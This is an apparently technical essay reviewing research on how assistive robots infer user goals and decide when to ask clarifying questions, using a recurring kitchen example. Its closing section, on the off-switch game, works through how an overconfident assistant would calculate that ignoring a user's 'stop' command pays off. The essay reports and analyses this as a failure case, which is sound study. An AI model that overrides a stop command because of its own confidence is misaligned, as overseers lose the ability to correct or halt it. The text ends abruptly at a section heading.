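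GAP uses objections as evidence. It keeps many hypotheses about what the user is doing and learns from past days how probable each move is for each goal. If the user exactly reverses one of the robot's placements, GAP multiplies the weight of the hypotheses that had counted that placement as progress by

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+p}$$

where $p$ is the learned probability of the move. For $p$ = 0.5, this reduces the weight by a factor of about 500. If the kitchen assistant treated a rejected cup of coffee this way, the odds of coffee to broth would fall from 900 to 1.8 at once. That is a sensible response to a clear refusal, but too strong if the user only moved the cup to wipe the counter.

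The robot's mistakes also end up in its training data, because GAP and the earlier systems retrain every five days on records that include the robot's own actions. When Patel and Chernova trained GAP without the actions that the scripted user had rejected, the net actions saved fell by 14.3 percentage points. They suspect that the remaining data no longer resembled the homes where the robot had to work. It may therefore be better to keep the mistakes in the records and mark them as the robot's.

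GAP also uses how often the user builds on a placement, instead of undoing it, to estimate how acceptable that placement is. If someone wanted a bowl on the table but makes do with it on the counter, the estimate for the counter would rise, and the robot would become more likely to leave the bowl there again.

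## A cooking robot that asks when it is unsure

A robot that learns from rejected help has to make the mistake first. Asking first can prevent the mistake but interrupts the user, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rule for a cooking robot. With its method, BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference), the robot infers a person's goal from both what they say they want and what they do, and asks a question when it is too unsure of the goal.

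### From a loose wish to a recipe

The person and the robot take turns. The person might say "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and fetch some oats. A language model then proposes dishes that fit the request, the actions so far and the available ingredients, and a language model also scores how well each dish fits. The robot gets its probabilities from these scores. After each action, it adds dishes that have become plausible and drops those that no longer fit.

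To choose its own action, the robot looks a few turns ahead and gives every possible action $a$ a score:

$$S(a)=\sum_g w_g F_g(a)+\sum_l w_l F_l(a)$$

$F_g(a)$ is how much action $a$ helps with dish $g$, $F_l(a)$ is how well it fits the stated preference $l$, and the weights $w$ set how much each counts. The robot adds the scores along each sequence of actions and takes the first action of the best sequence. If fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait are both likely, cutting fruit scores well, so the robot can help before it knows which dish the person wants.

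BALI has no separate prior over dishes. The language model receives the request and the actions together, so its output already combines common sense with the evidence. Tempering that output would therefore flatten what the robot has learned from the person as well as the model's prior assumptions.

### Measuring doubt

BALI measures the robot's uncertainty by the *entropy* of its beliefs:

$$H=-\sum_g P(g)\log P(g)$$

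Entropy is zero when one goal has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ goals are equally likely. For the four drinks in the kitchen example, the maximum is 1.39. The language-model prior has an entropy of 0.38, or 27% of the maximum, because it puts most of its probability on coffee.

The robot compares this entropy with an interruption cost that depends on the time $\Delta t$ since its last question. The cost starts at $C_{\max}$ and falls in a straight line to $C_{\min}$ after $T_q$ steps:

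$$C(\Delta t)=C_{\max}-(C_{\max}-C_{\min})\frac{\Delta t}{T_q}\quad\text{for }\Delta t<T_q$$

$C$ then stays at $C_{\min}$. The robot asks a question when $H>C(\Delta t)\log n$, which means the entropy exceeds a fraction $C$ of its maximum. With illustrative values of $C_{\max}$ = 1, $C_{\min}$ = 0.6 and $T_q$ = 4, the robot can't ask again right after a question. Two steps later, it can ask if the entropy exceeds 80% of its maximum, and from the fourth step on, 60% is the threshold.

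The robot then picks the question that should reduce entropy the most. For each possible answer it works out what it would believe afterwards, and the value of the question is

$$\Delta H=H-\sum_{\text{ans}}P(\text{ans})\,H(g\mid\text{ans})$$

In the kitchen, the entropy is 0.89 after four actions that suggest broth. Asking whether the user wants something savory would lower it by 0.67 on average, because the answer separates broth from coffee. Asking about tea would lower it by only 0.20, and asking whether they want a hot drink would not lower it at all.

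BALI simplifies this by treating all answers as equally likely, which overrates questions about improbable goals. Before the user's first action, the savory question is worth 0.008, but the simplification raises its score to 0.19. This happens to favor unusual users, although the question about tea would still score higher.

The robot decides whether to ask by comparing the total entropy with a penalty for interrupting. It uses the expected information only to choose the question, so it could interrupt someone even when none of its questions would help much. The paper instead describes the robot as asking when the expected information outweighs the penalty.

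### What the questions added

Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated interactions. They had a language model propose 50 food preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and matched them by hand to 30 recipes. Each simulated user stated two preferences, then cooked a recipe chosen at random from those that satisfied both. In the main experiment, the robot didn't know the list of recipes. They counted each unnecessary step as a mistake. The recipes took 22.7 steps on average.

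| Method | Mistakes | Top guess right | Right dish in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model choosing actions directly | 13.09 | 56.4% | 87.3% |
| Larger language model choosing actions directly | 11.40 | 45.4% | 74.9% |
| Actions only, ignoring stated preferences | 11.75 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| GOOD (Ma and colleagues' dialog program) | 13.44 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
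| BALI with questions, small model | 4.10 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
| BALI with questions, larger model | 3.12 | 78.9% | 98.9% |

Combining language, actions and planning accounts for most of the reduction in mistakes, since BALI makes fewer than half as many as any baseline even without asking questions. With the small model, asking questions prevented another 0.80 mistakes. The robot asked 1.94 questions per interaction on average, so preventing one mistake took more than two questions. The drop to 3.12 also reflects the better language model.

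Questions helped much more with naming the dish. That makes sense if the robot was mostly choosing among similar dishes, because many of its steps would have been useful for all of them. However, the paper's figure for when the robot made its last incorrect guess looks wrong. With questions, that guess reportedly came 6% to 7% of the way through. All later guesses would then be right, which implies an accuracy of at least 93%, not 75% to 79%. Perhaps the two measures define a correct guess differently.

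When the robot knew the 30 recipes, it made 1.92 mistakes without asking questions and 1.64 when it could ask. When it also knew many ways of preparing each recipe, it made 0.12 mistakes without asking and none when it asked an average of 1.23 questions. So asking works very well when the right goal is on the list and the robot knows how people pursue it.

Three people from the research group who hadn't worked on the project also tried a real robot arm with mock ingredients. One wanted "something quick" and began a smoothie, but the robot started blending before all the ingredients were in. Another wanted "something healthy". The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and when they answered the bowl, it helped make a salad, though it also poured oil they didn't want. These trials show that the system can run on a real robot, at 12 to 14 seconds per step, but three people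 are too few to measure how well it works.

None of this tests unusual users, because the simulated people never made a mistake or changed their goal, and their stated preferences always fit what they cooked. Choosing the recipe at random did at least make the less obvious dishes that fit a request as likely as the obvious ones.

### When a wrong guess looks certain

A rule based on entropy measures only how unsure the robot is, so it can't detect a belief that is confident but wrong. The next table shows this for the kitchen assistant and a user who wants broth. Each cell gives the entropy as a percentage of its maximum under the original prior, the uniform mixture (ε = 0.2) and the tempered prior (λ = 0.5).

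| Actions suggesting broth | Original prior | Mixed prior | Tempered prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 56% | 65% |
| 1 | 29% | 72% | 76% |
| 2 | 34% | 68% | 84% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% | 56% |
| 4 | 65% | 11% | 21% |
| 5 | 46% | 3% | 6% |

Suppose the assistant asks when entropy exceeds 60% of the maximum. With the original prior, it first asks after the fourth action, one action before broth would have become its best guess anyway. With a threshold of 65%, it would switch from confidently making coffee to confidently making broth without ever asking, because the entropy peaks at 64.6%.

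With the mixed prior, the assistant asks after the first action that suggests broth. One coffee drinker in ten also starts with such an action, so the assistant questions some typical users too. With the tempered prior, it asks before the user has done anything, so it bothers every coffee drinker every morning. This difference depends on the threshold. At 55%, the assistant with the mixed prior would also ask everyone at the start.

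### Asking because of what the user did

A robot could instead react to *surprise*, which is high when its beliefs gave the user's action a low probability. This can work even when the robot is confident, because a robot that is sure the user wants coffee will be surprised if the user does something that doesn't fit. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used this idea for a small drone flying near a person. The drone predicts that the person will walk straight to a known goal. When the person swerves around a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about, the drone lowers its estimate of β and plans a more cautious path. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm later lowered its estimate of β in a similar way after corrections it couldn't explain. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*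 (2022) also has the robot check afterwards how probable the person's action was under its model.

Raw surprise would be a poor trigger in the kitchen, because half of a coffee drinker's moves aren't the best ones for making coffee, and each of those is about as surprising as reaching for a soup bowl. Surprise is more useful when the person's goal is missing from the list, as with the poached eggs.

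For a goal that is on the list, a better trigger for a question is a rival goal that explains the actions much better than the favorite does. The assistant could ask as soon as the combined Bayes factor for any rival reaches 25. Two actions that suggest broth are enough, however small broth's prior probability. Each move by a coffee drinker multiplies the factor for broth by 5 with probability 0.1, divides it by 5 with probability 0.5, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The factor has a 1 in 5 chance of ever rising to 5, and so a 1 in 25 chance of ever reaching 25. With three rival drinks, at most 12% of coffee drinkers would ever get an unnecessary question.

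With this trigger, the robot identifies the broth drinker two actions sooner than it does using the entropy rule with the original prior. But if that prior is accurate, on most mornings that begin with two such actions, the person is still a coffee drinker. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how annoying the question is and how bad the wrong drink would be.

In another paper from the same group, *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a cooking robot detects from a person's actions that they have switched recipes. It keeps several subsets of the person's past actions that might still be relevant, and infers a switch when none of them fits any way it knows of making a dish. In one demonstration, a researcher who had been making a smoothie put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, and the robot recognized the change to a parfait.

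The robot carries out steps that many dishes share, without asking the person anything. This leaves the person to do the steps that reveal their choice. In simulations with 870 pairs of recipes, the robot recognized the person's new goal sooner than a Bayesian filter designed for changing goals, even when the person made a mistake on 10% of their steps. However, its test of whether actions fit a recipe is strict, so it can take a mistake that matches no recipe for a change of mind. It can also miss a real change while the old and new dishes share their steps.

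Sometimes a robot can't ask and has to wait for enough evidence. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) calculates the longest time a robot might need to become 90% sure of a person's goal. In one simulation, a self-driving car turned left while an oncoming driver might go straight or turn. When the car committed to one prediction after a fixed 0.33 seconds and had the wrong prior, the smallest gap between the cars averaged −1.55 meters, meaning that they overlapped. When it stayed prepared for both possibilities until the calculated time, the smallest gap averaged 0.54 meters with the wrong prior and 0.58 with the right one. The wrong prior still made the car less efficient, but the car no longer relied on detecting its own uncertainty.

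### Calibrated questions

Language models' confidence can also be wrong whoever the user is. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with KnowNo, a method that uses past cases to decide how low an option's probability must be before the robot can ignore it. A language model proposes four next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. The researchers do the same for the past cases, which are about 400 calibration scenarios in which they know the right answer.

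To be right in 85% of new cases, the basic method sorts the calibration scenarios by the probability the model gave the right option and finds a cutoff that the right option meets in 341 of the 400. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that meets the cutoff. If only one remains, it acts, and otherwise it asks. This technique, *conformal prediction*, guarantees that the set $C$ contains the right option $y$ with at least the chosen probability:

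$$P(y\in C)\ge 1-\epsilon$$

The allowed error rate, ε, is 0.15 here. The guarantee doesn't require the language model to be well calibrated, but new scenarios must come from the same distribution as the old ones. The guarantee covers completed tasks only if the person also answers the robot's questions correctly.

In a food-sorting task with a target success rate of 75%, the robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% for a version that never asked for help. The robot that could ask needed help at some point in 92% of its trials. For kitchen tasks, Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, whose answers were biased toward certain option letters. The robot still met its 85% target, but it asked for help 86% of the time, up from 67% before the switch.

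Later methods tried to reduce unnecessary questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) did better than KnowNo at the same 85% target, and better still without conformal prediction, though it then lost the guarantee. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested KnowNo and two related methods on 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. One instruction in each pair was ambiguous, such as a request for coffee in "a mug" when there were two. In most setups the robot either always asked or never did. The researchers suspect that it often failed to ask because the models, especially GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave their first choice far more probability than the other options. Those models are old now, but the entropy rule has the same weakness in the kitchen.

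Another approach is to train the decision itself. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, had a home robot help ten simulated people over several days and learn when to ask. They measure its performance by

$$U=\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1+\text{questions per step}}$$

A robot that is always right but asks once per step scores 0.5, the same as one that never asks and is right half the time. A robot prompted with examples of when to ask was very accurate but asked the most questions. A policy trained by reinforcement learning was also accurate and asked less often. A robot given an uncertainty-based prompt scored well on several later days but was less accurate overall.

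### Why an average guarantee can miss the unusual user

A robot can meet KnowNo's 85% target while failing every person with an unusual goal. Suppose a kitchen assistant calibrates on a large population in which the language model's prior is exactly right. The model gives coffee a probability of 0.90 every morning, and coffee is the right answer on 90% of mornings, so the cutoff for an 85% target is 0.90. Only coffee meets that cutoff, so the assistant makes it for everyone and never asks. It is right 90% of the time overall, which exceeds the target, but it is always wrong for people who want broth.

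Raising the target to 95% isn't enough to fix this. The set then contains coffee and tea, so the assistant asks every user which of the two they want, and broth still isn't an option.

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over a population, but people often want a guarantee for a given individual. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) discusses this problem. An exact guarantee for an individual is impossible without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites an earlier result that when people's features vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must return a trivial set. A robot using such a method would have to keep every option and always ask.

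If there are only a few goals, a designer could instead calibrate separately for each one, given enough past mornings when people wanted broth. But before anyone acts, the language model assigns broth the same probability, 0.001, for every user. A set that includes broth for broth drinkers therefore includes it for coffee drinkers too, and the assistant has to ask everyone. The assistant can tell the two groups apart only by using something about the particular user, such as their actions or history.

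Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration data from the person it lives with. The average would then cover this person's own mornings. With an 85% target, the method needs at least six mornings before it can exclude any option. But if the user wanted broth on all six, the cutoff drops to 0.001, every drink meets it, and the assistant asks every morning. Calibration has corrected how much the assistant relies on the language model's probabilities, but it hasn't improved them. To stop asking, the assistant would also have to use those six mornings to raise the probability it assigns to broth.

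## Assistants that weigh the value of a question against its cost

An entropy rule like BALI's treats doubt about a drink and doubt about a medicine alike, because it considers how unsure the assistant is but not how much harm a mistake would do. Decision theorists have had a measure that counts both since the 1960s. The *value of information* is the expected gain from acting after an answer instead of acting now. If $U(a,g)$ is how good action $a$ is for someone with goal $g$, the value of question $q$ is

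$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_y P(y\mid q)\,\max_a\sum_g P(g\mid y)\,U(a,g)\;-\;\max_a\sum_g P(g)\,U(a,g)$$

For each possible answer $y$, the assistant works out what it would then believe and how valuable its best action would be. It averages these values over the answers and subtracts the value of the best action available now. If the difference exceeds the cost of the question, it should ask.

A question that can't change the action has no value, however much uncertainty it removes. Suppose the kitchen assistant's list split coffee into "coffee at the table" and "coffee on the sofa", each with probability 0.45. Asking which one the user wants would reduce the entropy by 0.62, more than the total entropy of the original list of four drinks, but the assistant would make the same coffee either way.

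### The rule in the kitchen

Suppose the right drink is worth 1, a wrong one costs $L$, and asking "What would you like?" costs $c$ and always gets a correct answer. If the likeliest drink has probability $p$, making it now is worth $p-(1-p)L$ on average. Asking first is worth $1-c$. Asking is therefore better when

$$(1-p)(1+L)>c$$

The left side is the chance of a mistake times the difference in value between the right drink and a wrong one. Asking is also better than doing nothing, which is worth 0, as long as $c$ is below 1. The same rule can be written as $p<1-c/(1+L)$, a confidence threshold that depends on the stakes. With $c$ = 0.25, the assistant should ask when $p$ is below 0.875 if $L$ = 1, and below 0.975 if $L$ = 9.

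The table shows the value of asking before the user has done anything. The last row is an assistant with a more extreme prior.

| Prior | Probability of coffee | Value of asking, $L$ = 1 | Value of asking, $L$ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.900 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Uniform mixture, ε = 0.2 | 0.770 | 0.46 | 2.30 |
| Tempered, λ = 0.5 | 0.677 | 0.65 | 3.23 |
| Overconfident | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

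At $L$ = 1, the assistant with the unmodified prior makes coffee without asking. It would still do so after two actions that suggest broth, when coffee has a probability of 0.879, and would first ask after the third, when the probability falls to 0.801. With the uniform mixture, it asks at once. At $L$ = 9, which might apply if the wrong drink would make the user ill, it asks at once with either prior. The overconfident assistant wouldn't ask unless $L$ were above 249.

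If coffee is really the goal on 90% of mornings, the overconfident assistant expects to gain 0.99 by making coffee at $L$ = 9, but its actual average is 0. Asking would have been worth 0.75. The assistant can't detect this error by computing the value of the question, because it uses the same mistaken belief to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. A designer therefore has to correct the prior before the assistant computes that value. Inflating $L$ is a poor substitute, because an $L$ of 250 would make the overconfident assistant ask, but would also make it ask when it is rightly 99% sure of the goal.

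The loss from an unnecessary question is at most $c$, while the loss from failing to ask can be as high as $1+L-c$. If the unmodified prior is accurate and $L = 1$, the mixture's unnecessary question causes an average loss of only 0.05 per user. This asymmetry favors the less confident of two priors when the designer can't tell which is better and mistakes cause large losses.

### Goals written as sentences

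Most assistants have no fixed list of goals and no table of what each action is worth. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) use language models to supply both. Their method, REVOIR, represents the user's possible intentions as ordinary sentences. One of its tests uses ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions.

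REVOIR first has a language model propose five things the user might mean and score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. It rescales the scores to sum to 1 and uses them as probabilities. The model then proposes five clarifying questions and predicts how a user with each intention would reply. For each reply, REVOIR updates the probabilities, drafts the response it would then give, and has the model grade that response. It asks the best question if the question's value, minus the cost of reading and answering it, exceeds the value of responding right away.

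REVOIR has no separate prior that a designer could temper. The model uses its common sense when it proposes five intentions, and any other intention has probability zero until the model proposes it. The scoring scale moderates the confidence somewhat, since scores of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give the favorite a probability of only 0.71. But if the other four score 0, the favorite's probability is 1. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' priors put too much weight on a few hypotheses.

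The other test is a simulation in which a household robot prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as nondairy milk. The score is the share of these preferences that the robot satisfies. With users it hadn't seen before, REVOIR scored 49.5%, nearly the same as a robot that always asked, while asking about an eleventh as many questions. When the prompt also included other users' preferences, the score rose to 56.0%. This addition affected only how REVOIR updated its beliefs, so the gain of 6.5 points suggests that better beliefs improve decisions even when the asking rule stays the same. A model fine-tuned to ask questions scored about 44% and asked five times as many questions as REVOIR. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so the test provides little evidence of how REVOIR behaves when the penalty for interrupting is high.

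### Acting first and being corrected

Sometimes the best way to find out what someone wants is to offer them something. Suppose the user can send back a wrong drink and get the right one, and the delay and annoyance cost them $k$. Acting is then worth $1-(1-p)k$, and the assistant should ask only if

$$(1-p)\,k>c$$

If $k$ is less than $c$, acting is better than asking however unsure the assistant is, because everyone has to answer a question but only the people who get the wrong drink have to correct it. With $c$ = 0.25 and $k$ = 0.5, asking is better only when $p$ is below 0.5. Easy correction also makes an overconfident prior less harmful, because the user loses $k$ instead of $1+L$ when the guess is wrong.

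This depends on the user speaking up. If a share $r$ of people with the wrong drink send it back and the rest put up with it, the rule becomes

$$(1-p)\,[\,r k+(1-r)(1+L)\,]>c$$

In the earlier example of people who go along with a mistake, 45% of those who wanted broth accepted coffee, so $r$ = 0.55. With $k$ = 0.5 and $L$ = 1, the threshold for asking rises from 0.5 to 0.79, and an assistant with the mixed prior should again ask at the start.

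Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with the ambiguous questions. The assistant's first answer was final in one version, while a simulated user could correct it in the other. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The first number in each cell is the average number of clarifications (questions plus any corrections), and the second is the correctness of the final answer, which another language model scored from 0 to 1.

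| Method | First answer final | User can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answering without asking | 0 / 0.49 | 0 / 0.49 |
| REVOIR, lowest word budget | 1.9 / 0.54 | 2.2 / 0.56 |
| REVOIR, higher word budget | 5.2 / 0.55 | 3.6 / 0.57 |
| REIGN (REVOIR with information gain as its aim) | 5.3 / 0.54 | 6.9 / 0.58 |
| Asking until entropy is low | 3.9 / 0.52 | 11.9 / 0.54 |
| ReAct (reasoning without explicit beliefs) | 3.8 / 0.54 | 5.1 / 0.57 |
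| ReAct, majority of 20 samples | 5.6 / 0.56 | 7.2 / 0.55 |

The word budget is how much the user is willing to read and write per message without penalty. When corrections became possible, REVOIR needed fewer clarifications at every budget except the lowest, while the other methods needed more. REVOIR mainly reduces effort. The differences in correctness are small, and the highest score in each column belongs to a method that asked more than REVOIR did.

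The results for newer models vary. With GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR was the most accurate method when the user could correct it, and ReAct tended to ask less when the model reasoned for longer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better when it asked no questions, because it listed several versions of the film and the actor in each, and the judge didn't penalize long answers. Covering several meanings at once is easy in text, but a kitchen assistant would have to make four drinks to do the same.

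REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the most probable intention. This assumes that the assistant's probabilities are accurate and that users correct every mistake. A designer could check the first assumption by counting corrections. If an assistant assigns 99.9% probability to its guess every morning but users correct it on one morning in ten, its prior is wrong.

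A small study casts doubt on the second assumption. Nine people read conversations and an explanation of what the user had meant, then judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, and more than half of those 10 conflicted with the intended meaning. Real users may therefore correct fewer mistakes than simulated ones, which would make acting first less informative than these results suggest.

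### Stakes against a fixed confidence threshold

A common alternative is to ask until the model's confidence reaches a fixed level, such as 90%. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a value-of-information rule, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the paper's method, the language model estimates the probability of each possible user goal and predicts the answers to multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. The assistant keeps asking as long as the best question is worth more than it costs.

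Their case study of a guessing game and a medical diagnosis shows why the stakes matter. A correct animal guess earned 1 point, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and each question subtracted 0.05. Using the value rule, the assistant correctly guessed an alpaca after eight questions, with only 55% confidence. Reaching a 90% threshold would have taken 17 questions. In the diagnosis, confidence reached 90% after nine questions, but the leading diagnosis was wrong. Under the value rule, another question was still worth 0.70 points, so the assistant continued to question 13 and reached the correct diagnosis.

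The table gives GPT-4.1's average points after deductions for asking questions. The guessing figures combine ten animal games with one diagnosis. For the fixed threshold and the fixed number of questions, the table shows the score from the best setting, which a designer wouldn't know in advance.

| Task and cost per question | Value rule | Best threshold | Best fixed number | No questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
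| Guessing, 0.01 | 14.14 | 11.49 | 14.40 | 0.70 |
| Guessing, 0.05 | 9.07 | 7.84 | 8.30 | 0.70 |
| Flights, 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Flights, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Shopping, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Shopping, 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The flight task is the most relevant, because the assistant sees five of the user's past choices before deciding whether to ask. At the lower cost, the value rule averaged 1.5 questions and predicted the user's choice as well as an assistant that always asked four. Dong and colleagues don't report whether the rule helped users with unusual tastes more or less than others. In the shopping task, whose requests left out details such as size or color, the rule had no clear advantage.

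It did worse when questions were expensive. In a separate set of guessing results with Gemini, it scored 1.38 at a cost of 0.10, behind a tuned threshold at 2.28. At a cost of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. With accurate beliefs, this rule can't lose to silence on average, because it asks only when it expects a net gain. Unless the result is due to chance, then, Gemini must have overestimated what the answers would add. The models were also less well calibrated on diagnoses than on animals. (The paper's two sets of Gemini results disagree, with 8.64 and 7.38 for the same rule at a cost of 0.01, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

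### Asking before the work is done

An answer is worth less once the assistant has done work that depends on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by removing a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplying it partway through the task. They argue that the value of an answer at time $t$ is at most

$$\mathrm{VoI}(t)\le\mathrm{VoI}(0)\,(1-C(t))$$

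where $C(t)$ is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, for tasks that involve using software tools and for code repair.

| Missing information | In the instructions | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Data source, tool use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
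| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Data source, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal early restored almost all of the lost performance, but learning it late did not help. According to the paper's summary, an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but this was not true in code repair, where even very late answers helped. The samples are small, and the tool-use results for goals come from only 18 combinations of task and model. In a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, the agents succeeded too rarely for timing to have a clear effect.

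Models that could choose when to ask didn't ask early. In 100 office sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52%, with the first coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with the first coming 50% of the way through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

So an overconfident prior also makes the assistant ask at a worse time. At $L = 1$, the kitchen assistant with the unmodified prior would ask only after the third action that suggests broth, and by then it may have ground the beans and warmed the milk.

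### Several tasks and one person

The cost of a question also depends on what else needs the user's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that work for one person and each lack a piece of information. An agent can search old records for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available only some of the time and can answer one question per period.

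It can be better for an agent to ask sooner when it has other work to do, because it can work while it waits for the answer. In one example, giving an agent one more unit of independent work changes its best first move from searching to asking, and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A low number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's attention.

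Scoring each task separately also can't determine the order of the questions. Suppose task A is urgent but its missing information is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its information probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a third task that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, since A probably won't need an answer.

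Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. On 864 small synthetic problems, its cost was on average 0.07% above the best possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three simple asking rules. They also tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol agents on purchasing tasks. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, its cost was 11.2% lower than that of a policy that ignored the other tasks. That estimate is imprecise because it comes from only ten sets of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27.2%, but it is close to the 9.4% the model predicts.

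Agents in this model never act on a guess, so the model doesn't cover the choice between trusting a prior and asking, but its lesson still applies to the kitchen. If the user has other questions to answer and $c$ rises from 0.25 to 0.50, the threshold at $L$ = 1 falls from 0.875 to 0.75. An assistant with the mixed prior then makes coffee without asking, and one with the unmodified prior waits for the fourth action that suggests broth.

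### When the answer is unreliable

The rule so far assumes that the user answers correctly. If they say "I'm not sure" with probability $d$, and the reply reveals nothing, the assistant is no better informed than before but has still interrupted them. It should then ask only if

$$(1-d)(1-p)(1+L)>c$$

With $d$ = 0.2, $L$ = 1 and $c$ = 0.25, the threshold falls from 0.875 to 0.844.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested replies like this by having the simulated user sometimes say that they didn't remember or that the assistant should guess. REVOIR wasn't designed for such replies, but when they made up 20% of the total, it was still the most accurate method on two Llama models if the first answer was final. REVOIR and REIGN also maintained their performance at rates of up to 90% on the smaller model, while the ReAct methods got worse.

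A false answer is more dangerous than an empty one, because it can move the assistant toward the wrong goal. None of these four studies tested false answers or answers that contradict what the user has done. Bayes' rule does say how to combine the two. An answer $y$ to question $q$ is another piece of evidence, with its own likelihood:

$$P(g\mid a_{1:n},y)\propto P(g)\,P(a_{1:n}\mid g)\,P(y\mid g,q,a_{1:n})$$

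An answer should count for less the more often people with other goals would give it. Suppose the assistant asks "Coffee?" and everyone who wants coffee says yes, but so do 30% of those who want something else, because they aren't listening. A yes then has a Bayes factor of only 3.3 in favor of coffee, which makes it weaker evidence than a single action that suggests broth. "No, broth" is much stronger evidence. If 70% of people who want broth say it, and one in 10,000 people who want coffee says it by mistake, the factor is 7,000. That turns odds of 900 to 1 for coffee into about 8 to 1 for broth. Careless answers tend to agree with the assistant's guess, so an answer that contradicts the guess usually deserves more weight.

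Suppose the user has taken five actions that suggest broth, making the odds 3.5 to 1 for broth, and then says yes to "Coffee?" The odds are now about even, so the assistant is less sure than before it asked. Another question is worth nearly 1 at $L$ = 1 if it gets a correct answer. Repeating "Coffee?" would probably get the same absent-minded yes, which the assistant shouldn't count as independent evidence. "Coffee or broth?" is harder to answer without listening.

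People can also answer carefully and still do something else. In the flight study by Qiu and colleagues, participants' choices often didn't match the general tastes they had stated. An answer about what someone wants right now should predict their next action better. A user who says they are giving up coffee and then reaches for it may have slipped, changed their mind, or described a long-term wish. An assistant that always favored the words, or always favored the actions, would get some of these cases wrong. If a mistake would have serious consequences, the assistant can mention the conflict and ask which drink the user wants this morning.

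## A stop command that contradicts the assistant's belief

If an assistant treats everything a user says as evidence, a strong enough prior can outweigh it. This is harder to accept when the user says "stop", because people say it when they think the assistant has gone wrong, and an assistant that has gone wrong may still be confident that it is right.

### Why an uncertain robot has a reason to stop

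Researchers study this problem with *assistance games*, in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but only the person knows what they are. The robot starts with a prior over *reward functions*, which assign each action a value to the person, and treats the person's behavior as evidence about the true one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such a robot would let the person switch it off. The robot can take an action worth $U$ to the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

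A rational person allows the action only when it does them no harm. Compared with the better of the robot's other two options, waiting therefore gains

$$\Delta=\min\{E[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ E[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\}$$

This is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The argument is the same as for the value of information, since the robot learns from the person's choice whether the action is good.

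The reason to wait is weaker when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. A robot that is certain of an action's value has no reason to wait unless the person always chooses correctly.

Suppose the right drink in the kitchen is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −9 and stopping is worth 0. The user stops 99% of wrong drinks and 1% of right ones, so a stop multiplies the odds that the drink is wrong by 99. An assistant that was 90% sure coffee was right obeys the stop. One that was 99.9% sure is still 91% sure after the stop, so it expects to gain 0.91 − 9 × 0.09 = 0.10 by continuing and ignores the user.

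### A sign error

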